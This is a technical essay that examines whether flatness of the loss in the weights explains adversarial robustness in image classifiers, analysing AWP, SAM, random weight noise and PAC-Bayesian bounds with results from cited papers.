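One theoretical result seems to connect flatness with the robust generalization gap directly, but it concerns a different kind of flatness. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proved that with high probability

$$\rho_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \rho_{\text{train}} + N^{-\frac{1}{D+2}}\; O\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big\|\Big]\right)$$

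where $N$ is the number of training images, $D$ is the number of values in each image, and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is the expected adversarial loss on new images. They call the expression in the brackets global flatness. It is the steepest slope of the loss near an image, averaged over all the images that could occur. The slope is taken with respect to the pixels, so the bound doesn't involve moving the weights at all.

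The bound is also too loose to predict the size of a gap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with 50,000 training images the factor in front is $50{,}000^{-1/3074} \approx 0.996$. Doubling the training set would reduce the factor by about 0.02%.

Li and Li's experiments are more informative than their proof. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the slope of the loss grew much faster near test images than near training images, and the generalization gap widened as it did. They conclude that the network memorizes its training images by flattening the loss in a small region around each one, but not elsewhere. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that networks with a steeper loss around the training images tended to have smaller generalization gaps.

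Flatness around the training images can therefore be a sign of overfitting. Flatness in the weights is a separate property, so this isn't evidence against it, but Li and Li's bound also can't justify AWP without an argument linking the two kinds of flatness.

### Flatness and confidence

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, provide such a link for the last layer of a network. They split the network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final weight matrix $W$, which turns those numbers into class scores. An attack on the image $x$ changes its features. Walter and colleagues write the new features as $\phi(x') = \phi(x) + \Delta A\,\phi(x)$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta$ is the size of the change. The class scores are then

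$$W\phi(x') = (W + \Delta W A)\,\phi(x)$$

so altering the image has the same effect on the scores as shifting the last layer's weights. If the loss is flat in those weights, a small attack can't raise it much. At a minimum, an attack of L2 length $\delta$ satisfies

$$\ell(x') - \ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{L^2\delta^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{kmL^6\delta^3}{24r^3}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

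Here $\kappa$ is the sharpness, $p_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$, $L$ limits how fast the features can change with the image, $r$ is the smallest length the features can have, and $k$ and $m$ are the dimensions of $W$. The second term doesn't contain $\kappa$, so even a perfectly flat loss guarantees robustness only up to a certain distance from the image.

The formula for $\kappa$ also shows that flatness depends on confidence. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%, whether or not that class is correct. Walter and colleagues measured sharpness at each step of a PGD attack. It peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong answer, so the resulting adversarial examples lay in very flat regions.

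They also changed the flatness of trained networks directly by multiplying $W$ by a constant $s$ between 0.25 and 50. With a large $s$, the loss stayed almost constant over the first steps of an attack and then rose sharply. The flat region around each image was wider, but still too small to stop the attack from changing the label.

This kind of flattening can't improve robust accuracy. Multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number $s$ leaves the highest score highest, so the network's answer for each image, altered or not, stays the same. Yet the sharpness can change enormously. If a two-class network gives the correct class of an image a probability of 90%, multiplying the scores by $s = 10$ reduces $\kappa$ by a factor of about three million.

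The relative limits used by Stutz and colleagues don't remove this effect, because the last layer's scale changes the loss itself. A difference in flatness between two networks can therefore partly reflect a difference in how confident they are. But Walter and colleagues studied networks that weren't adversarially trained, and measured the flatness of one layer. Their experiments show that flatness alone isn't enough for robustness, but don't test whether AWP's flattening helps.

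### Sharper but more robust in distributed training

*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) gives another counterexample from adversarial training itself. It compares two ways of splitting the training among several computers. In centralized training, all the computers update one shared network. In decentralized training, each computer has its own copy of the network and repeatedly averages its weights with its neighbours'.

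Their theory predicts that with large batches and a small bound on the input perturbation, decentralized training leaves the region around a local minimum faster and therefore tends to settle in flatter minima. Results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet matched this prediction. With larger bounds, decentralized training sometimes produced the sharper networks instead.

With large batches, the decentralized networks had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, even where they were sharper. Cao and colleagues attribute this to optimization, since centralized training with large batches was worse at reducing the adversarial loss under strong attacks. As with Entropy-SGD, the centralized networks were flatter in these cases but had learned the training task less well.

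## Must the weight perturbation be adversarial, and must the inputs be too?

AWP searches for worst-case changes to both the images and the weights. Perturbing the weights with plain random noise instead of searching barely improves test robustness, although a more elaborate method based on random noise does help. Keeping the weight search but training on unaltered images reduces robustness much more than switching to random weight noise does, leaving a network that withstands only very weak attacks.

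### How much each kind of step raises the loss

Let $g$ be the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights and $H$ its Hessian. For a short step $v$,

$$\rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + g\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v$$

An adversarial step of length $r$ points along the gradient, so with $\hat g = g/\|g\|$ it raises the loss by about

$$r\,\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}r^2\,\hat g^\top H \hat g$$

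A random step is as likely to go downhill as uphill, so its first-order term averages to zero. Averaging the second-order term over all directions leaves the mean Hessian eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$, and the expected rise is only

$$\tfrac{1}{2}r^2\,\bar\lambda$$

Even with two weights, an adversarial step raises the loss much more than a random one. In the earlier worked example with a single input, the adversarial step has length 0.224 and raises the loss by 0.031, of which 0.029 comes from the first-order term. A random step of the same length raises it by 0.0009 on average, about 33 times less.

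In a real network the difference is greater. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along the gradient. For a PreAct ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, that is about 1/3,300. The mean eigenvalue is also small if the loss curves steeply in only a few directions. Suppose 1,000 of the 11 million eigenvalues are 1,000 and the rest are zero. The mean is then 0.09, and a random step must be about 100 times longer than a step along a steep direction to produce the same second-order term.

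Pandey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity*, use a similar comparison to argue for random noise. They retrain image-segmentation networks in stages, with few labelled images at each stage, and add less noise to weights that have large gradients. They estimate that a worst-case perturbation raises the loss in proportion to the largest eigenvalue, while their noise raises it in proportion to the mean eigenvalue. They count the smaller rise as an advantage because it disturbs training less. For AWP it is a drawback, because the method works by reducing the rise and has little to reduce when a perturbation barely changes the loss. Their estimate also omits the first-order term, which is zero at a minimum of the loss over the whole training set but rarely zero on the single batch AWP uses to compute its gradient.

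### Random noise in place of the adversarial step

Wu and colleagues compared adversarial and random weight perturbations on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18. They first perturbed a network that had already been adversarially trained. An adversarial perturbation with $\gamma = 0.005$ raised its loss far more than any random perturbation did. Random perturbations had an obvious effect only at $\gamma = 1$, where the noise is as large as the weights.

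They then trained networks with each kind of perturbation, using values of $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 2. AWP already helped at 0.001, but random weight perturbation changed almost nothing up to 0.3. It began to flatten the landscape at 0.6, but noise that large made the training images so hard to fit that training robustness collapsed and test robustness fell with it.

Random noise needed a perturbation 200 times larger than AWP's ($\gamma = 1$ rather than 0.005) to produce a landscape about as flat. This is striking because Wu and colleagues plot the landscape along random directions, the same kind that the random-noise network was trained against. The two networks are another example of similar flatness with very different robustness.

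### A more elaborate use of random noise

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, had more success with random noise. They start from TRADES. If small Gaussian noise $u$ is added to the weights, the outputs become approximately

$$f_{w+u}(x) \approx f_w(x) + \nabla_w f_w(x)^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top \nabla_w^2 f_w(x)\,u$$

TRADES penalizes differences in the first term between an unaltered image and its attacked version. Jin and colleagues also penalize differences in the other two terms, so the network learns to react to weight noise in the same way for both images. Ordinary random weight perturbation computes the loss at noisy weights without a separate penalty for these differences.

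They tested the method both on plain TRADES and on TRADES with AWP. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, with the usual bound of 8/255:

| Dataset and network | TRADES (%) | With random noise (%) | With AWP (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
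| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.4 |

Random noise matches AWP on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, but gains less in the other three rows. On the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, noise alone gains 1.2 points, AWP alone gains 3.2, and the combination gains 4.4, exactly the sum of the two. The two perturbations therefore seem to help in different ways, and noise looks more useful as an addition to AWP than as a replacement. Adding noise to AWP also raised accuracy on unaltered images, by 0.95 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.33 on CIFAR-100.

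The gains of about a point are less certain than they appear in the table. When Jin and colleagues varied the strength of the extra penalties on a PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 48.4% to 50.3% with no steady trend, and they used these results to choose the strength for the other experiments. On the Wide ResNet, the method also took 42% longer per epoch than AWP (2,362 seconds against 1,666) and used twice as much memory.

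### When random noise beats the adversarial step

A random perturbation can be the better choice when the weights themselves will be noisy in use. This happens on analog chips, which store each weight as an imprecise physical quantity. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, either with random weight noise or with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes an adversarial step in the weights. They then added random noise to the finished network's weights and measured its accuracy on unaltered test images. The table gives the best result for each method at each noise level:

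| Noise in the finished weights | Ordinary training (%) | SAM (%) | Random noise in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.31 | 81.15 | 78.96 |
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 79.12 | 77.65 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.82 | 76.26 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 66.51 | 71.04 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 53.61 | 61.36 |

Training with SAM works better when the network must withstand little noise, and training with random noise works better when it must withstand a lot. Withstanding more noise requires larger perturbations in training, and SAM works poorly with these. Jacobson and colleagues found that large adversarial steps quickly push the network into a flat region where the gradients are tiny, so training stalls before the loss is low. Gradually increasing the perturbation from zero reduced the problem and, at the highest noise level, raised accuracy to 60.24% with SAM and 65.27% with random noise.

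Image classifiers on ordinary hardware run with exact weights. AWP perturbs the weights only during training, so it doesn't need to match any test-time noise and can use the small perturbations at which adversarial steps work best. But Jacobson and colleagues didn't attack the images, so their results don't show which kind of noise makes a model more robust to altered inputs.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

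SAM is close to AWP without the attack on the images. Wu and colleagues posted AWP in April 2020. Foret and colleagues posted SAM in October of the same year, as a way to improve accuracy on unaltered images. Its objective is

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le r} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Setting the input bound $\epsilon$ to zero in AWP's objective gives SAM's objective, except for the limit on the weight perturbation $v$. SAM uses a single radius $r$ for all the weights, so layers with large gradients move furthest, while AWP moves every layer by the same fraction of its norm. Otherwise the two methods update the weights in the same way.

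Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested SAM, adversarial training and AWP on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18. Their results can be arranged as an experiment that removes each perturbation in turn. The attack is AutoAttack with an L2 bound of 32/255, a quarter of the usual L2 bound:

| Images used in training | Weights not perturbed (%) | Weights perturbed (%) |
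|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Attacked, L-infinity bound 8/255 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Attacked, L2 bound 128/255 | 84.8 | 86.3 |

The top right figure is for SAM with $r = 0.4$. SAM improves robustness by 20.1 points over ordinary training and keeps 94.7% accuracy on unaltered images. But removing the attacked images from AWP lowers robustness by 28 to 35 points, while removing the weight perturbation lowers it by 0.6 to 1.5.

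Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues list 58.4% for SAM with $r = 0.5$. But the same table gives 57.8% for $r = 0.3$, while their main results give 47.8%, so its figures may contain an error. The gain also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points on the PreAct ResNet-18, 2.4 on a Wide ResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robustness from 2.5% to about 10%, while adversarial training achieved between 28% and 33%.

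SAM's protection fades quickly as the attack gets stronger. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, attacked the same type of network with PGD-10. With an L-infinity bound of 1/255, the network trained with SAM had 56.1% robust accuracy, compared with 39.6% for ordinary training. Doubling the bound to 2/255 reduced these figures to 15.6% and 8.9%. A network adversarially trained with a bound of 1/255 fell only from 86.4% to 75.5%.

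Neither Wei et al. nor Zhang et al. report CIFAR-10 results for SAM at the usual bound of 8/255, but its accuracy there would probably be close to zero. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy.

### Why perturbing the weights gives weak protection

Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's effect with a symmetry between weights and inputs. In a layer that computes $Wx$, changing the input by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to the output, and changing the weights by $V$ adds $Vx$. Training the later layers to tolerate one kind of change should therefore help them tolerate the other.

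Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove a version of this idea for whole networks. Weight shifts of length up to $(\sigma_x/\sigma_w)\,\epsilon$ can reproduce the effect of any image change of length up to $\epsilon$. $\sigma_x$ is the largest singular value of the output's derivative with respect to the image, taken over the dataset, and $\sigma_w$ is the smallest singular value of the derivative with respect to the weights. The more sensitive a network's output is to its input, the larger the weight shifts this guarantee requires.

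The theorem also allows a different weight shift for every image, whereas SAM uses one for the whole batch. In the single layer, the shift

$$V = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

has exactly the same effect on image $x$ as the attack $\delta$. On another image $x'$, it has the effect of adding the same pattern $\delta$, multiplied by $x\cdot x'/\|x\|^2$. One shared shift therefore cannot imitate PGD's separate attacks on each image.

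A related problem affects the bound by Walter and colleagues, which seemed to show that a flat loss in the last layer's weights limits the damage from a small attack. The bound holds at a minimum of the loss on the attacked image, but they also apply it at a minimum of the average loss over a dataset. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) proves that this second use is wrong, because the slopes for individual examples cancel out at a minimum of the average, but each one can still be steep.

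Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x = 1$, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the bound allows. The slope that the bound omits matters in trained networks too. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo moved each image's features by 0.1% of their length in the steepest direction. The slope term was typically about ten times as large as the bound's curvature term.

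SAM penalizes the slope and curvature of the average loss over a batch, so the loss can still be steep for individual images. An attacker needs only the slope for one image. Adversarial training acts on each image's slope directly.

Wei and colleagues compare the strength of adversarial training and SAM in a toy classifier. One feature matches the label with probability $p$, and the attacker can't flip it. Another $n$ features are only weakly related to the label, with mean $\eta$ in the label's direction, and the attacker can shift each of them by $\epsilon$. With the weights on the weak features fixed at 1, the classifier is more robust when the weight $w_1$ on the strong feature is larger. Adversarial training multiplies $w_1$ by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. For SAM with a shift of size $s$ in $w_1$, they derive a factor of $1+\tfrac{2}{3}s^2$.

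The proof of the SAM result contains a slip, replacing $e^{-w^2/2n}$ with $e^{-w^2}$. The correct factor for small shifts is

$$1+\frac{s^2}{3n}$$

With $p = 0.9$, $n = 100$ and $\eta = 0.1$, ordinary training gives $w_1 \approx 11$. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.05$ doubles this weight. A SAM shift of 1.1, a tenth of the ordinary weight, raises $w_1$ by 0.4%, whereas the published formula gives an increase of 81%. The toy model supports the claim that SAM is much weaker than adversarial training, but SAM's effect in this model is too small to explain the gains in real networks.

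Zhang and colleagues believe that SAM teaches a network to rely on features that are hard to alter, but Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that it mainly removes "adversarial bugs", weak spots peculiar to one trained network. To detect these bugs, they showed each successful adversarial image to four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If those networks' outputs hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a bug. If their outputs changed as well, it had probably altered features that all the networks use.

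They also made a set of adversarial images that don't fool the other networks. The random crops, flips and colour changes used in training restored the original label for about 86% of these images but under 5% of ordinary adversarial images, which suggests that the bugs are fragile.

In networks without adversarial training, a sizable share of weak attacks exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly altered shared features. Crawford and colleagues found that SAM protects specifically against bugs, which would explain why its benefit shrinks so much when the attack bound rises from 1/255 to 2/255. Adversarial training also protected against bugs, and it made the shared features harder to alter. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed a bound of about 32/255 to alter them reliably.

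### Adversarial training with a very small bound

Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a cheap substitute for adversarial training when accuracy on unaltered images matters most. The usual bound of 8/255 makes this look attractive, since adversarial training at that bound lowers ordinary accuracy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10. But SAM protects only against very small attacks, so the fairer comparison is with adversarial training at a very small bound. Wei and colleagues ran that comparison too, with PGD-10 at an L-infinity bound of 1/255 as the test attack:

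| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | CIFAR-100, unaltered (%) | CIFAR-100, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 76.9 | 13.6 |
| SAM, $r = 0.2$ | 95.5 | 48.9 | 78.5 | 23.1 |
| SAM, $r = 0.4$ | 94.7 | 56.1 | 78.7 | 28.3 |
| Adversarial, L2 bound 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity bound 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 73.1 | 60.4 |

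On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with the L2 bound of 16/255 is 0.2 points less accurate than SAM with $r = 0.4$ on unaltered images and 26.1 points more accurate on attacked ones. Its overall accuracy is higher if attackers alter at least 1% of the images. On CIFAR-100, it is 3.9 points less accurate on unaltered images and 24.5 points more accurate on attacked ones, so SAM is better overall if attackers alter fewer than about 14% of the images. SAM is a sensible choice when attacks are rare and weak, but it can't replace training on adversarial inputs in a system that has to expect attacks.

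SAM does use less compute, with two passes through the network per update instead of eleven. A one-step attack on the images would also need only two passes, and might be enough at such small bounds.

SAM compares better in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a photograph. Zhang and colleagues tested segmentation networks on VOC2012, a standard set of photographs, and scored them by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. SAM scored 68.6% on unaltered images and 40.4% under a PGD attack with a bound of 1/255, while ordinary training scored 66.9% and 37.7%. The best adversarially trained network scored 56.9% under attack but only 60.3% on unaltered images.

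## Do PAC-Bayesian bounds justify the method?

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues support AWP with a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse randomly perturbed networks can do on new data than on their training data. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't justify AWP. For a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it limits the robust error rate only to a value above 8,000, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The argument also gives no reason to prefer AWP's adversarial step to random noise, which worked much worse in experiments. Two later methods based on other PAC-Bayesian bounds improve robustness, but their bounds don't guarantee that improvement either.

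### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

Anyone who searches through enough networks will find one that does well on the training images by luck. PAC-Bayes theory makes an allowance for this search. Before seeing the training data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution $P$ over all possible weights, called the prior. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution $Q$, called the posterior, which usually consists of the trained weights plus random noise. The size of the allowance depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

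$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when $Q$ and $P$ are the same, and large when $Q$ gives high probability to weights that were very unlikely under $P$. For example, if the trainer picks one network from a million that were equally likely under the prior, the posterior puts all its probability on that network, and the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$.

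Real weights can take any value, so a single exact setting has zero probability under a continuous prior, and the divergence would be infinite. Adding noise to the trained weights avoids this. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, and the prior is centred at zero, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For a single weight of 3, the divergence is 4.5 with $\sigma = 1$ and 450 with $\sigma = 0.1$. A network that tolerates little noise in its weights needs a small $\sigma$, and therefore a larger allowance.

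Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, wrote the bound in a form that separates out the effect of the noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training images,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[L_{\text{test}}(w+u)\big] \;\le\; L(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(w+u)\big] - L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + \underbrace{4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}}_{\text{complexity term}}$$

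$u$ is the random noise, $L$ is the error rate on the training images, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error rate on new ones. In the example with a million networks, there is no noise, so the expected sharpness is zero. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the complexity term is 0.095. The chosen network's error on new images is therefore at most 9.5 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence.

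### The argument for AWP

To apply the bound to adversarial training, Wu and colleagues replace the ordinary error rate with the robust error rate. This is legitimate because each image still counts as either an error or a correct answer. They then set the noise in proportion to the trained weights, $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$, so the divergence depends only on $\alpha$. This makes the complexity term constant, leaving expected sharpness as the only part of the gap that training can reduce.

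An average can't exceed a maximum, so they continue with

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big] - \rho(w) \;\le\; \max_u \rho(w+u) - \rho(w)$$

AWP trains the network to keep the right-hand side small. Wu and colleagues conclude that this "theoretically justifies why AWP works".

### From the average to the worst case

The PAC-Bayesian argument stops supporting AWP when it moves from the average to the maximum. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random noise hardly changed the loss until the noise was about as large as the weights. AWP's perturbations are much smaller, so expected sharpness at that size must be close to zero even without AWP, leaving almost nothing for AWP to reduce.

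AWP reduces the worst-case rise in loss, but the theorem requires only a low average rise. Training with random noise would reduce the average directly, so by this argument it should work at least as well as AWP. It worked less well, and the bound can't explain why.

The inequality also requires a restriction on the noise. AWP searches for the maximum within a small region, but Gaussian noise can have any length, so the average includes some perturbations from outside that region. This is easy to fix because the length of the noise varies by only about 0.02% between draws with 11.2 million weights, roughly the number in a PreAct ResNet-18. Setting the typical length 0.1% below AWP's limit would keep all but about one draw in a million inside the region. The noise also needs a separate scale in each layer, since AWP limits each layer separately, but this leaves the divergence unchanged.

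### Other mismatches between the theorem and the method

The theorem bounds the average error of many networks with noise added to their weights, whereas the deployed network has no added noise. For noise this small, the noisy networks should behave almost identically to the deployed one.

A prior must not depend on the training data, but $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$ depends on the trained weights. The standard fix is to list many values of $\sigma$ before training and make the bound hold for all of them at once. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes this correction for a search over fewer than 20,000 values, which raises the logarithm in the bound from about $\ln(n/\delta)$ to $\ln(20{,}000\,n/\delta)$. This adds about 10 to the numerator of the complexity term, which is negligible here.

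The choice of loss matters more. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, and Wu and colleagues use the error rate, but AWP computes its gradients from the cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. This bound is uninformative once the average cross-entropy exceeds 0.69, because the error rate never exceeds 1.

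### How large is the bound?

Substituting $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$ into the formula from Neyshabur and colleagues gives a divergence of $1/(2\alpha^2)$. Wu and colleagues print $1/(2\alpha)$, without the square. The two differ by a factor of $1/\alpha$, which is very large when $\alpha$ is very small.

Gaussian noise on $d$ weights has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. To match AWP's limit of $\gamma\|w\|$, $\alpha$ must be $\gamma/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 11.2$ million and $\gamma = 0.005$, this is about 0.0000015. The divergence is then

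$$\frac{1}{2\alpha^2} = \frac{d}{2\gamma^2} = \frac{11{,}200{,}000}{2\times 0.005^2} \approx 2.24\times 10^{11}$$

and, with 50,000 training images, the complexity term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2.24\times 10^{11}}{50{,}000}} \approx 8{,}470$$

Statisticians call such a bound vacuous because it rules nothing out. The misprinted formula gives a complexity term of about 10, which makes that bound vacuous too.

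No reasonable choice of $\gamma$ fixes this. For this network and dataset, the complexity term is about $42/\gamma$, so doubling $\gamma$ to 0.01 only halves it. Reducing the term to 1 would take either noise with 42 times the norm of the weights or 3.6 trillion training images. Centring the prior on the network's initial weights would help, since the divergence would then depend on how far the weights moved in training. But for the term to fall to 1 at $\gamma = 0.005$, they could move by only about 1/8,500 of their final norm.

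PAC-Bayesian bounds for neural networks are not always vacuous. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful bound in 2017 for large networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. They chose the noise and the weights to minimize the bound, which AWP doesn't do.

### What a vacuous bound can still suggest

A bound can be far too large and still indicate which networks are likely to generalize well. Neyshabur and colleagues used theirs in this way. Its two terms are expected sharpness and the KL divergence. They wrote that these are not combined tightly, so instead of adding them, they plotted one against the other for many noise sizes and compared the curves of different networks.

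One experiment compared VGG-type networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10 with either correct or random labels. A network can memorize random labels, but it learns nothing useful for new images. Worst-case sharpness alone sometimes ranked the networks in the wrong order, with the random-label network flatter than the one trained on correct labels. Sharpness and divergence together distinguished the two kinds of network. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the random-label networks had the larger divergence.

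In another experiment, every network fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled images perfectly, but some also had to memorize additional images with random labels. The more random labels a network had memorized, the worse it did on new images. Sharpness alone again predicted this poorly, while the combined measure worked better. The combined measure failed in a third experiment, on small two-layer networks, where larger networks generalized better throughout but the measure stopped improving beyond 128 hidden units.

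Larger studies of ordinary training found a moderate relationship between measures of this kind and generalization. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared many such measures across over 10,000 networks, according to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026). The later paper also reports the 2019 study's rank correlations with generalization, on which a perfect measure would score 1. When combined with the weight norm, expected sharpness scored 0.360 and worst-case sharpness scored 0.398.

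This evidence concerns sharpness together with the size of the weights. When Wu and colleagues set the noise in proportion to the weights, the norm drops out of the bound and only expected sharpness remains. This is essentially the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues, which predicted the robust generalization gap poorly in Kim and colleagues' tests. The version of the bound used for AWP is therefore unlikely to predict the gap better.

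### Penalizing the trace of the Hessian

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, also consider AWP "only loosely connected to the bound". They set out to minimize a bound directly. The square root in the usual version makes this difficult, so they start from a linear one:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\rho_{\text{test}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\rho] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + C$$

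The analyst fixes $\beta$ in advance, usually in proportion to the number of training images, and $C$ doesn't depend on the posterior.

The prior gives every weight the same variance $\sigma_0^2$. The posterior is centred on the trained weights and may have a different variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each one. If $h_j$ is the curvature of the adversarial loss along weight $j$, small noise raises the expected loss by about $\tfrac12\sum_j \sigma_j^2 h_j$. Less noise reduces this cost but increases the divergence. The best compromise is

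$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \beta h_j$$

so the noise is smallest where the loss curves most steeply. Putting these variances back into the bound and simplifying gives

$$\rho(w) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\rho(w)\big) + C$$

The second term is ordinary weight decay. The third penalizes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues.

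Penalizing the trace of the Hessian is closer to PAC-Bayes theory than AWP is, because the average rise in loss under small random noise depends on that trace. The trainer can therefore penalize expected sharpness as strongly as necessary without adding noise to the network.

The result is still an approximation rather than a guarantee, because the derivation drops higher-order terms that could be large in a network with millions of weights. It is also likely to be vacuous. If 11.2 million weights keep their initial size and $\beta$ is 50,000, the weight-decay term alone is 112, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that bounds covering every minimum with a trace below some threshold also become vacuous if the threshold is too high.

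#### The algorithm

Computing the trace for a whole network is too expensive, and estimating it from random samples is too noisy for training. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize only the last layer, where the trace has an exact formula. For plain adversarial training, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z_i\|^2 \sum_k p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$$

where $z_i$ is the list of features that the last layer receives for attacked image $i$, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. PGD attacks the images as usual, and the trainer adds this quantity to the loss, multiplied by a constant. The features and probabilities are already available, so the method needs no extra pass through the network. With TRADES, the penalty has one part for the unaltered images and another for the attacked ones.

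For an image with features of length 10 and a two-class network that is 90% confident, the trace is $100 \times 0.18 = 18$. The best constant on ImageNet was 0.0005, so the trace term would add 0.009 to a cross-entropy of 0.105.

Like the sharpness measure of Walter and colleagues, the penalty falls when the network merely becomes more confident. Weight decay and the cross-entropy on misclassified images limit this effect.

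Wang and colleagues give two reasons why penalizing one layer might flatten the others. In a small three-layer network trained on 500 points, penalizing the last layer reduced the trace of the whole network almost as much as penalizing every layer, at least after 60 epochs. They also prove that the curvature in each layer of a ReLU network limits the curvature in the layer below. But the limit grows at each layer by a factor that depends on the weights. If that factor is 9, the limit is 3.5 billion times as large ten layers down. The proof also doesn't cover the vision transformers in their main experiments, which aren't plain ReLU networks.

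#### Results

Wang and colleagues trained large vision transformers that had already learned from another image collection. For CIFAR they added a million generated images, and for ImageNet they used no extra data. They tested with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack, so the scores may be slightly higher than under the full version. These are the results with plain adversarial training and an L-infinity bound of about 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet:

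| Method | CIFAR-10, ViT-L16 (%) | CIFAR-100, ViT-L16 (%) | ImageNet, ViT-B16 (%) | ImageNet, ViT-L16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 60.8 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 44.1 |
| Weight averaging | 61.7 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| AWP | 62.4 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
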